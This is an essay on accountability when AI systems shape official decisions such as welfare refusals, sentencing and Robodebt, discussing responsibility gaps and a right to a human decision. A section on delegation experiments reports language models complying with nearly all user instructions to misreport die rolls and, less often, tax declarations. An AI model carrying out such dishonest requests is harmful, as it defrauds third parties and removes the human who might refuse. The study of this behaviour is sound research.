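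The most important difference is what makes an answer right. If everyone forgot how to divide, 391 divided by 17 would still be 23, and a calculator that showed 24 would be wrong. No such fact settles whether the claimant had good cause. The office's best test of its system is a panel of experienced officials, and it will lose that test once nobody has experience deciding such files. The office might not notice the loss, because officials who have learned what "good cause" means from the system will tend to agree with it, which will raise the system's measured accuracy.

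This reply to the objection saves Smith's argument but also narrows it. Society gets by with a small number of people who understand how calculators work, and an office could get by with a small number of officials who judge excuses well, as long as they keep doing it. The office would have to decide who those officials are and give them the time.

How officials practise affects claimants. If they decided a random tenth of the files alone and their decisions stood, overall accuracy would drop from 90% to 89% on the figures used earlier, or about 100 more wrong decisions a year in an office with 10,000 files. They could instead practise on closed files with the system's recommendation hidden, then discuss the ones where they disagreed with it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors, with regular periods of work or simulation in which the AI is switched off, and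 separate records of how well they do with and without it. Such practice would take staff time and might show little benefit in most years. Smith expects the benefits of preserving judgement to become harder to measure as machines improve, so an office short of money will probably cut this practice first.

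## Who is responsible for a decision an AI system shaped

An official who is out of practice at judging excuses still signs the letters. Suppose he signs one that stops payments to the claimant who sat with her dying neighbour, and she appeals. By the time a tribunal finds that she had good cause, she has gone three months without the money and lost her flat. The official points out that the system recommended the refusal and drafted the letter, and the supplier that its contract required officials to check every draft. The manager who bought the system had seen good test results. All of this may be true, but the claimant still wants to know who is responsible.

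### Control, knowledge and the gap

Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if the person had enough control over what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what they were doing. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance of the facts, unless the ignorance was their own fault.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets these conditions. With the steps filled in, the argument runs:

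1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, and to control it they must be able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. If a lift falls because the manufacturer fitted a weak cable, the manufacturer is responsible. If the operator overloaded it against the instructions, the operator is.
3. What a learning machine does depends on what it has picked up from data or experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can, in principle, predict it.
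4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
6. So it can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to live with this gap or stop using such machines, and he thought stopping was unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as a matter of degree, so that the less people can control what a technology does or intervene in it, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

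Most language models do not go on learning once they are in use, but they are still unpredictable, because nobody can work out from billions of parameters what a model will output for a given file. The argument is weaker in what it requires people to be able to predict. The office could not have foreseen the error on this claimant's file, but it could easily have foreseen that the system would get some files wrong, and a test with unusual excuses might have shown which kind. Being unable to predict which claimant would be affected does not excuse the office, just as a driver who speeds through fog is not excused by being unable to predict whom he will hit.

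### Four things that can go missing

"Responsible" also has several meanings, and a decision can have someone responsible for it in one sense and nobody in another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four gaps. The examples in the last column apply them to the welfare office:

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
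| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the payment stopped anyway |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | A colleague asks the official why neighbours don't count, and he has no idea |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can judge it | A parliamentary committee asks the same question, and the office refers it to a supplier that keeps its methods secret |
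| Active responsibility | People's awareness of what they ought to prevent, and their ability and will to prevent it | The engineers worry about fraud and never think about carers |

The two accountability gaps are failures of *answerability*, the duty to give reasons for a decision when asked. Someone can be answerable without having done anything wrong, although people often treat answerability as a milder form of blame. For example, an official who rightly continues a payment should still be able to say why.

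Legal liability is a separate question of who has to pay or face punishment. Parliament could make the office compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, even if no official was careless. The claimant would get her money, but she might still find nobody to blame or who could explain the refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting too much from such laws. Courts can act only on harm that somebody can prove, so careless work that happens to hurt no one goes unpunished, and a rich company may pay the damages and carry on.

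None of these gaps is new. Political theorists have long written about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them did enough to deserve blame for it. This can happen even in an office that uses only paper files. AI adds systems that even their developers struggle to explain. It also continues a change that began with earlier software. Case managers who met claimants used to have a good deal of discretion, and much of it has passed to the people who turn the law into code and prepare the data, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the mistakes of the systems some American states used to allocate welfare.

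In the benefits case, a contractor may have typed "good cause means illness or caring for relatives" into the system's instructions without noticing that this was a decision. That definition settled more cases than any official does in a career.

### The case against a gap

Several philosophers think that Matthias gave up on human responsibility too soon. The argument for a responsibility gap in the use of autonomous weapons assumes that commanders do not control whether a weapon causes unjustified harm. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects that assumption and argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. A commander who sends a weapon into a town has not chosen its targets, but he chose to send it and could have kept it back. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding people responsible is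 a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine, so a technology that does not fit the old pattern need not create a responsibility gap.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree with part of this. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians can be to blame, and so can a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. By the same reasoning, the manager of the welfare office is to blame if she knew, or would have known if she had asked, that the system treated the rule's examples as a complete list. But she is to blame for choosing a bad system, not for deciding that this woman should lose her income, because she never considered the woman.

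Even if the manager tests the system on strange excuses, the supplier fixes what she finds, and the official reads the file properly, the decision may still be wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare such cases to a bridge that collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Nobody is then to blame, but Simpson and Müller don't consider this a moral problem if the technology reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

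Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some gaps in blame are tolerable, but object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, the way engineers have for bridges. They also distrust a standard based on what is technically feasible, because engineers would end up deciding when engineers are to blame. Courts used to judge medical negligence largely by what other doctors considered acceptable, but have moved away from this, partly because doctors' opinions can reflect their own interests.

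This is a good objection to letting suppliers write the standard, but it doesn't show that nobody could write a fair one. The welfare office also made blameless mistakes before it had AI. A conscientious official could misread an ambiguous letter, leaving the claimant with nobody to blame. The philosopher Peter Königs takes a similarly relaxed view in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?*

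The sceptics' argument therefore closes most of the culpability gap, and the rest looks bearable. It does much less to close the other gaps. Blaming the manager does not give the official any reasons to offer the claimant. The manager can defend her choice of system before a parliamentary committee, but she may be unable to say why the system refused people who cared for neighbours. And proving that managers and engineers are responsible does not make them aware of their responsibility or give them the time and training to act on it.

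### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" as a demand, and for some years it had no agreed meaning. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it one in 2018, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to use it against all four gaps. Control in the engineer's sense means that a person's actions reliably cause the machine's behaviour. Meaningful human control instead requires two conditions:

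- *Tracking*: the people, software and rules together respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing*: for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use knows enough about what it can and cannot do, and also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it and is able to live up to that.

The office as a whole can meet the tracking condition even if the software alone does not. The software may make the same recommendation whether the neighbour's nurse was due within minutes or not until evening. The office still tracks the reason that matters if the official notices the difference and decides accordingly, but not if he signs whatever the software recommends.

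Either condition can hold without the other. An accurate system might respond to every relevant detail in a file although nobody in the office understands its limits, so tracking holds but tracing fails. Tracing might hold without tracking if a well-trained official knows that the system overlooks neighbours, accepts that he will have to answer for the result, and signs anyway because his manager wants fewer payments.

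A 2018 accident in Arizona shows why it matters where one looks for control when assigning responsibility. An Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed, with an operator behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged the operator, not the company. She had control in the engineer's sense, since she could have braked, and she had been looking away from the road. But people are bad at watching for rare failures, and that was the job the company had designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The official who has to check forty files a day, each needing fifteen minutes, risks becoming one.

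Tracing helps here because it depends on what the person could understand and do, and it can lead back to a manager or a regulator. It also explains why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think explainable software is neither enough nor always necessary. An explanation that a specialist can produce six months later does not help the official prevent anything. Someone who knows that a system is opaque and often wrong about unusual excuses can be responsible for relying on it, even if nobody can explain its individual outputs.

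The tracking condition is hard to use because someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. A system that refused every doubtful case would track the finance ministry's reason to save money, but not the claimant's reason to want her rent paid.

### Which decisions may people delegate at all?

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that accounts of meaningful human control begin with how to keep control of a decision already handed to a machine, when the first question is which decisions people may hand over.

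An office might use software to rate claimants' honesty from photographs of their faces. Its staff could know the system's limits, a named official could accept responsibility for every rating, and the ratings could change when the faces change. Improving oversight would still not be enough, because the office should not be judging honesty by faces, with or without software.

A defender of tracking could answer that a face is not a relevant reason, so the system fails the condition. That seems right, but it partly concedes Robbins's point, because the office must already have worked out what the decision should depend on to know what the system ought to track. Once it has done that, it may find that it can write a plain rule or that it needs an official to talk to the claimant. In the benefits case, software can count the missed appointments, but no arrangement of logins and signatures can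 settle whether it may also decide what the exception is for, because that is not a question about control.

The conditions still apply alongside Robbins's question. An office with good grounds for delegating routine files also needs somebody who understands the system and notices when a file is not routine.

### Must defensible use remain tool use?

Mühlhoff argues that the use of a language model is defensible only if it remains tool use. In his view, this requires users to keep epistemic control over the knowledge on which the output rests, exercise their own independent judgement, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, he thinks delegation threatens to become "moral abdication".

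Automated grading, one of his two cases, illustrates these conditions. A teacher who pastes in an essay and asks for a mark out of twenty could check the result, but she has handed over the judgement of how good the essay is. If a pupil asks why he got eleven, she can read out the model's comments but may not be able to say whether she agrees with them. If she instead reads the essay and decides on a mark herself, then asks the model to list every claim the pupil made without evidence, she is using the model as a tool and can check its list against the essay.

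Users can also lose control of the evidence in his other case, the termination of public contracts. For example, ProPublica reported that the "munchable" tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and sometimes got the contracts' value wildly wrong. A reviewer who saw only the tool's list could not know that a contract's main services appeared on a page the model had never processed. The reviewer would also have had to guess what "munchable" covered, because the person who wrote the prompt had already decided that.

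Mühlhoff's condition is too strict to apply to every use of a language model. A tourist who has a model translate a menu has no control over the knowledge behind the translation and could not justify it to anyone, but she has not abdicated anything. Doctors are also right to rely on laboratory tests whose workings they could not explain, because somebody has validated the tests. In both cases, nobody is entitled to hear the user's own reasons for the translation or the test result, though the doctor must still be able to justify the treatment.

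Mühlhoff's condition is much more convincing for decisions that someone has to justify to the person they affect. The pupil can ask for the reasons for his mark, and a supplier can ask why the department ended its contract. A teacher who cannot answer has a problem even if the model gave the right mark. This narrower version also allows more delegation than "tool use" suggests, since a teacher could test the model's proposed mark against the essay and adopt it as her own. But seeing that mark may make it much harder for her to judge the essay for herself.

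### Checking the reason before acting on it

The debate about responsibility gaps mostly concerns what happens after a harm. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina thinks this is the wrong place to begin. She describes AI as a technology of cognition that people incorporate into their own thinking, where it replaces something they would otherwise have found out or worked out themselves.

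In her example, you have to decide whether to adopt an animal that you cannot see. Your only information is the output of a classifier with a reported high success rate, which gives a percentage for "dog". You do not know that all the wolves in the pictures used to develop it stood in snow, and that it relies on the snow to recognise wolves. One way to think about your responsibility is to ask who would be to blame if the animal turned out to be a wolf. Babushkina wants you to ask instead how you can make sure that you don't take a wolf home to your children. She calls this responsibility *in* decision-making, as opposed to responsibility *for* it, and argues that it brings a duty to evaluate the output as a reason:

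1. You should adopt the animal only if it is a dog.
2. You can act only on your belief that it is a dog, so you need a good reason for that belief.
3. Your only reason is the classifier's output.
4. So before you act, you must find out whether the output is a good reason, which means finding out something about how the system produces it.
5. If you can't, you should look for another way to check, or admit that you are taking a risk with other people's safety.

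Babushkina concludes that nobody should use AI for decisions without an additional check on the truth. She argues that such systems only fit new information into patterns from old information and do not aim at truth, so a correct belief based on their output is largely luck. This goes too far, because a thermometer does not aim at truth either, yet someone who relies on a tested one is not lucky to know the temperature. A good record on cases of the same kind can serve as the additional check. Her wolf example shows why the cases must be similar, since a record based on snowy pictures is little evidence of how well a system will recognise a wolf on grass.

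The duty suits the official because it doesn't require him to understand the network. But before he treats "no good cause" as a reason to stop a payment, he ought to know whether anyone has tested the system on excuses outside the rule's examples. If nobody has, he needs to keep that gap in mind when he reads the file.

Babushkina writes that AI does not excuse its users as a gun to the head would, because they remain free and can get the relevant information. They may be to blame even for letting their own understanding deteriorate. That seems fair to someone who chooses to rely on a chatbot for everyday decisions, but it is harder on an official whose employer introduced the system, set how many files he must process, and never gave him the test results.

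### Delegation as a way to avoid accountability

In a June 2026 Atlantic essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that anyone who delegates a decision to a language model is trying to get rid of accountability for it. In his view, a company that markets its model as having good values is offering customers a way to avoid responsibility. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that he also denies in the essay that AI is conscious.

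Chiang does not believe that people can pass their responsibility to the model, because nobody can fine or imprison it and it has no friends whose respect it could lose. The person remains responsible for whatever she does, but he expects her to be less conscious of this than if she had read around or asked people she knew. His account therefore leaves no gap in culpability, but active responsibility suffers because people stop thinking of the decision as theirs.

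Not everyone who delegates a decision to AI is trying to avoid responsibility. A woman who asks a chatbot at two in the morning about moving her father into a care home may do so because she feels the responsibility so strongly. Officials delegate because they have forty files to get through. People also used consultants, committees and horoscopes to avoid blame long before chatbots existed, and Chiang offers no evidence that asking a model makes people feel less responsible than asking a friend does. But some people probably do use AI to avoid responsibility, and an experiment can test whether delegating to it makes bad behaviour easier.

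### The experiments on delegation and dishonesty

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which people can cheat without getting caught. Participants see a die roll in private and report the result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a 6 earns 60.

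In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Chance determined how they could instruct it. A second study, with 801 people, let them choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Both studies produced nearly the same results:

| How the person acted | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
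| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 2, report…" | About 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat. Someone who writes "if it is a 2, report a 6" can hardly avoid seeing that he is lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same lie without spelling it out. Honesty fell further than the researchers expected among people who wrote explicit rules, which suggests that delegating to a machine had some effect even when the instructions were unambiguous.

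Part of the drop in honesty among people who used the dial may come from its design. The dial had seven settings, and if only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, people who set it slightly towards profit counted as partial cheaters. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, and when they renamed the ends of the dial.

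These participants could hardly claim ignorance. When Köbis and colleagues showed the sets of examples to a separate group, that group's most common predictions of what the machine would do were accurate. Somebody who trains a machine on a list of sixes controls what it does and can usually predict it, so he meets both conditions of responsibility, even though the vague interface lets him feel less responsible.

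In further studies, people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people. In a similar task, participants declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

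People and language models differed far more in how they responded than in the instructions they received. When people were told to cheat fully, they complied in about 25 to 40% of cases, even though complying would have earned them money. Language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Of the four models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests to cheat on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

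The researchers tried to prevent the cheating by adding messages. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked better than general reminders about fairness, and it worked best when attached to the user's own instructions. An office could hardly rely on that, since the person who wants the AI to cheat would have to leave the ban in. All four models are now old, and their successors may refuse more often. The finding about interfaces is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns the people who give the instructions.

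The results partly support Chiang. Delegation did make people less honest, but the size of the effect depended on the interface. Honesty fell moderately with explicit rules and collapsed with the dial, so whoever designs the interface has some responsibility for what people do with it. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, which suggests that most were not looking for a way to avoid responsibility.

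### The official who signs

The welfare office may have something close to a dial marked "maximise savings", such as a spending target. A manager who would be ashamed to write "refuse everyone who cares for a neighbour" might be comfortable telling the supplier to cut spending by a tenth. If the supplier adjusts the system until it meets the target, and the easiest way to meet it is to refuse unusual excuses, carers lose their payments although nobody decided that they should. The manager could have foreseen that the savings would come from somebody, so she is more to blame than the official, even though she never mentioned neighbours.

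The official's share of the responsibility depends on what he did before he signed. If he read the file, thought about the neighbour and concluded that she did not count, the decision is his, even though he did not draft the letter. If he had time to open the file but read only the draft, he is to blame for that, even when the draft is right. If he had no time, most of the blame moves to whoever set the pace, though he could still have said that he was signing letters he had not checked. If he read the file carefully but saw nothing wrong, because ten years of accepting recommendations had made him worse at spotting errors, it would be cruel to blame him for this particular claimant. The responsibility then goes back to the people who let that happen, and perhaps to his own conduct some years earlier.

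In all these cases, the official who signs the letter is answerable. The letter says that an official has considered the claimant's circumstances, and his signature implies that he can explain the result. If he can't, the signature is misleading, even if the system reached the right decision. Either way, the office remains liable for the claimant's lost payments and must answer publicly for its interpretation of "good cause", which he did not choose.

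Köbis and colleagues' results suggest another reason to keep the official who signs the letters. Most people who were told to cheat refused. If a manager told forty officials to reject carers, a few would probably object, and one might call a journalist. An AI system may draft every rejection letter it is told to, so if the official signs without reading, nobody is left who might refuse. The office could ask him to add a sentence to each rejection letter, in his own words, naming the fact in the file that came closest to changing his mind, which would be hard to do if he had read only the draft.

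## What is owed to the person the decision is about

The claimant who sat with her dying neighbour plainly has a complaint, because she lost money she should have kept. A harder case is a man who missed three appointments to sit with a neighbour who only had a cold. The office's AI system output "stop payment", and his payment stopped. Suppose this was the right decision, and any sensible official would have made it. If he then learns that nobody at the office read his letter, has the office wronged him?

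If the office wronged him even though it reached the right result, the wrong must lie in how it treated him. He might say that it owed him reasons he could dispute, that it should have considered him and not just people like him, or that someone accountable for such decisions should have made this one. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers all these kinds of argument and concludes that none justifies a general right to have a person decide.

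### Reasons that a person can dispute

Reasons help people catch mistakes. If the office writes that a cold is not serious enough, the man can answer that it was pneumonia, but he can't do that if it writes only that he did not meet the conditions. This doesn't explain why it is wrong to withhold reasons for a correct decision, which has no mistake to catch. Some legal theorists therefore hold that giving reasons is also a form of respect, because it treats people as able to understand a decision and argue with it.

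Huq replies that governments constantly act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns down most of the cases people bring to it without explaining why. He also thinks a machine's decision has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose its data and its goal. But those reasons explain why the office has this system, not why it rejected the man's excuse. A language model could write him a letter about his excuse, but the reasons in the letter may not be the ones that produced the decision. If researchers solved that problem, he would have reasons he could dispute, even though no official had thought of them. A right to reasons therefore does not by itself give him a right to a human decision.

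He would still need somebody to hear the dispute. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq argues in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* that appeals to a person can create more errors than they remove. His example is wealthy parents who talk officials into raising the low grades their children deserved.

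Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of those refusals are wrong. A fifth of the people wrongly refused appeal, and so do a fifth of those rightly refused, so the reviewer sees 20 wrong refusals and 180 right ones. He reverses 18 of the wrong ones, but also 27 of the right ones, because some people argue well. The appeals have raised the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 109.

Huq's worry is realistic. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. But an error count gives every error the same weight. If wrongly stopping a payment does nine times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, the appeals prevented 18 × 9 = 162 units of harm and caused 27. The balance might be different for appeals against bail decisions, since a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime.

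### Considering the person and not the type

People often object that a machine treats them as a statistic. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. That is a good objection to a scoring system that has no field for information about neighbours, but it is less convincing against a language model that can process the man's letter. The objection also can't be to generalisations as such, because human officials rely on them too. An official who believes the claimant's story about her neighbour is assuming that few people would invent such a thing.

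An example that Huq borrows from the philosopher Martin Smith makes the objection more precise. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen turns out to have been red, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, perhaps a problem with her eyesight. Her belief, unlike the owner's, depended on the colour of the screen at that moment.

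Suppose the office stopped the man's payment because nine out of ten people who miss three Monday appointments have no excuse. He had none, but the office would have stopped his payment even if he had missed the appointments because his neighbour was dying. He has a real complaint even though the decision was correct, because the office would have treated him the same way whether or not he deserved it.

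The complaint gives him a claim to a decision that responds to his circumstances, which a machine might make even when a hurried official does not. Huq also limits the complaint to findings about the past, particularly those that assign blame. Nobody can observe whether someone will reoffend, so a forecast has to rely on what similar people did.

When sentencing an offender, a judge punishes him for what he did and also considers what he may do next. Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, while he said that he drove it only afterwards. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* explains that COMPAS compares a person's information with that of a similar group. Loomis objected that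 he could not challenge the score's validity because the company kept its method secret, and that the program took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) because the judge had also relied on other, independent factors. It ruled that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The court also required warnings to accompany the scores, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. One warning is that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

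The ruling protects defendants less than it seems to. The judge had no need to cite the score unless it affected the sentence, and if it did, part of the sentence rested on a calculation that neither Loomis nor the judge could examine. A warning does not help a judge examine it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges who consider such scores to set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. That would help, provided judges had to give reasons beyond the program's high-risk rating.

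### How language models decide legal cases

Unlike COMPAS, which gave the judge a number, a language model can write a whole judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated international war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students had responded in the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, and none worked.

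A war crimes defendant's likeability may have nothing to do with whether the lower court applied the law correctly, and an unlikeable defendant could fairly complain about judges who let it matter. That the judges were swayed by it therefore doesn't show that they considered the defendant as an individual and the model did not. In another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules without error. But University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Eric Posner doubts this shows the models would be good judges. In an April 2026 lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

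Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a more worrying difference between AI models and people. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid.

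If the welfare office's model behaved like this, whoever wrote its instructions would in effect decide the claimant's case. "Apply the rule" might count against her, while "do what is fair" might help her, but also the man whose neighbour had a cold. A good official would take the rule seriously and still ask whether its examples were meant to be complete, and neither instruction gets the model to do that. None of these models is recent, and newer ones may strike a better balance. An office could check by running the same files under both instructions.

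*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences given by models and judges with the judges' average, and found that every model deviated from it less than the judges did. This suggests that using models could make a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge they get. It is weaker evidence that the models are accurate, because a judge who rightly gave an unusual offender an unusual sentence would count as less accurate by this measure.

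### A decision by an answerable office

Posner said in his lecture that when the arguments on each side are evenly balanced, he would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He wants somebody to argue with. Consistency isn't his reason, since a coin flip is equally random whoever makes it.

According to Legal Theory Blog, Thomas A. Smith, whose essay on deferring to better machines was discussed earlier, distinguishes deciding one's own affairs from deciding for others. A woman choosing a career may weigh how much it matters to her to take part in the choice. When an official decides for others, the reason to preserve human judgement is that those people have a claim to a decision by an answerable office. In court, Smith says, this claim belongs to the litigant, not the judge.

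A judge therefore cannot keep the machine out merely because she finds judging fulfilling, or give up her role because she is tired. It may also follow that litigants can waive their claim to have a person decide. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitration platform, and two companies that choose it to save money have little to complain about if a person never considers their dispute. But a benefits claimant who must choose between a machine's decision today and an official's in eight months does not waive that claim freely.

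Smith allows judges to use a more accurate machine but requires them to *adopt* its analysis, not merely sign it. One plausible test of whether a judge has adopted it is to ask her something the draft does not cover. Suppose the man's lawyer asks whether he would have had good cause if the neighbour had been 90 and living alone. A judge who has adopted the analysis can work out an answer and defend it without having to ask the machine.

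Smith thinks this resolves the apparent conflict between accuracy and judicial independence, but it does so only when the machine's analysis convinces the judge. She may study the analysis carefully and still disagree with it, even though the machine has usually been right in past disagreements. She cannot adopt a conclusion she rejects, so she has to choose between a decision she can defend and one that is more likely to be correct.

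Whether a judge can justify deferring to a machine depends on the question. If the question is whether a defendant will turn up for trial, she can say that she follows the machine's prediction because it has a better record than hers. She can defend that reason, and the defendant's lawyer can dispute it by challenging the record. If the question is whether there was good cause, the machine's record shows only how often it agreed with other people's judgements, and she should not abandon her own judgement for that reason alone.

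A judge can also adopt an analysis conscientiously and still miss the question that mattered. Smith warns that systems that prepare the record can determine which questions reach the judge before anyone has exercised judgement, and that reviewing outcomes will not detect this. In the benefits case, the system might present the issue as whether the neighbour was a relative, and the judge might answer correctly without asking whether the list of relatives was meant to be complete. The claimant would probably notice the omission at once, so the office could send her the summary and the list of issues before anyone decides, and ask what is missing.

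By Smith's standard, the man whose neighbour had a cold has a complaint, though it seems a small one. Drivers who get a correct speeding ticket from a camera do not usually feel wronged, as long as they can appeal to someone who can cancel it. An official who read the man's letter when he asked and explained why the refusal stood would have given him most of what he was owed. But when people stand to lose the money they live on, the office shouldn't make them all ask for a hearing, because those who most need one may be the least able to request it.

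### Huq's alternative

Huq doubts that people get more respect from human officials than from machines. An official may dislike a claimant, judge her for her circumstances, or rush through her file, and some people would rather tell a program about their debts than tell a stranger. He suspects that the demand for a human decision may be little more than a preference about how to deal with the state, and that later generations may not share it.

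In its place, he proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. The system must not rely on flawed data, and it must meet the usual standards of performance and the requirements of due process, privacy and equality. People could enforce this right in court, but the remedy would usually be to repair the system for everyone rather than have an official reconsider one case. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

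Under this right, if a good system wrongly refuses someone, he has still received everything he was owed. Huq compares this to criminal trials, where proof beyond reasonable doubt still allows some wrongful convictions. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because a person who can show that he was wrongly convicted may ask a court to overturn the conviction, and nobody would tell him that the overall error rate was acceptable.

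Huq and Smith disagree less about the benefits case than one might expect. Huq thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, and deciding whether someone had good cause has one. But he regards this as a technical limit, one he did not expect machines to overcome in the foreseeable future. He was writing mostly about systems that predict. If machines became good at ethical decisions, his objection would disappear, but Smith's would remain because it concerns whether the office can answer for the decision.

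### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government claimed money from people without evidence about their own circumstances. From 2015 to 2019, the department that ran welfare payments used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

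This gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount all year, which many people on benefits do not. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. In simplified form:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
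| Benefit she correctly received | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | Not claimed | $150 |

The last row assumes that she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above $100, so an income of $1,000 reduces her $600 by $450. The scheme would treat her earnings as hidden and calculate a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

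Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the department sent as many as 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to explain the discrepancy. Some had to find payslips from years earlier, from employers that no longer existed. If they could not, or if the letter went to an old address, the department based their debt on the averaged figure. This moved the burden of proof from the government, which had the legal power to obtain the records, to people who often could not get them.

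In 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Approving a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. She heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

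Robodebt was a fixed rule that people had written, not a system that learned from data, so it provides little evidence about how accurate learning systems are. It does show that explainable software is not enough to protect people, since anyone who knew the rule could have found the flaw by hand. A program that used employers' records for each fortnight would have avoided most of the false debts without an official reading any files, which supports Huq's view that people are owed a better system.

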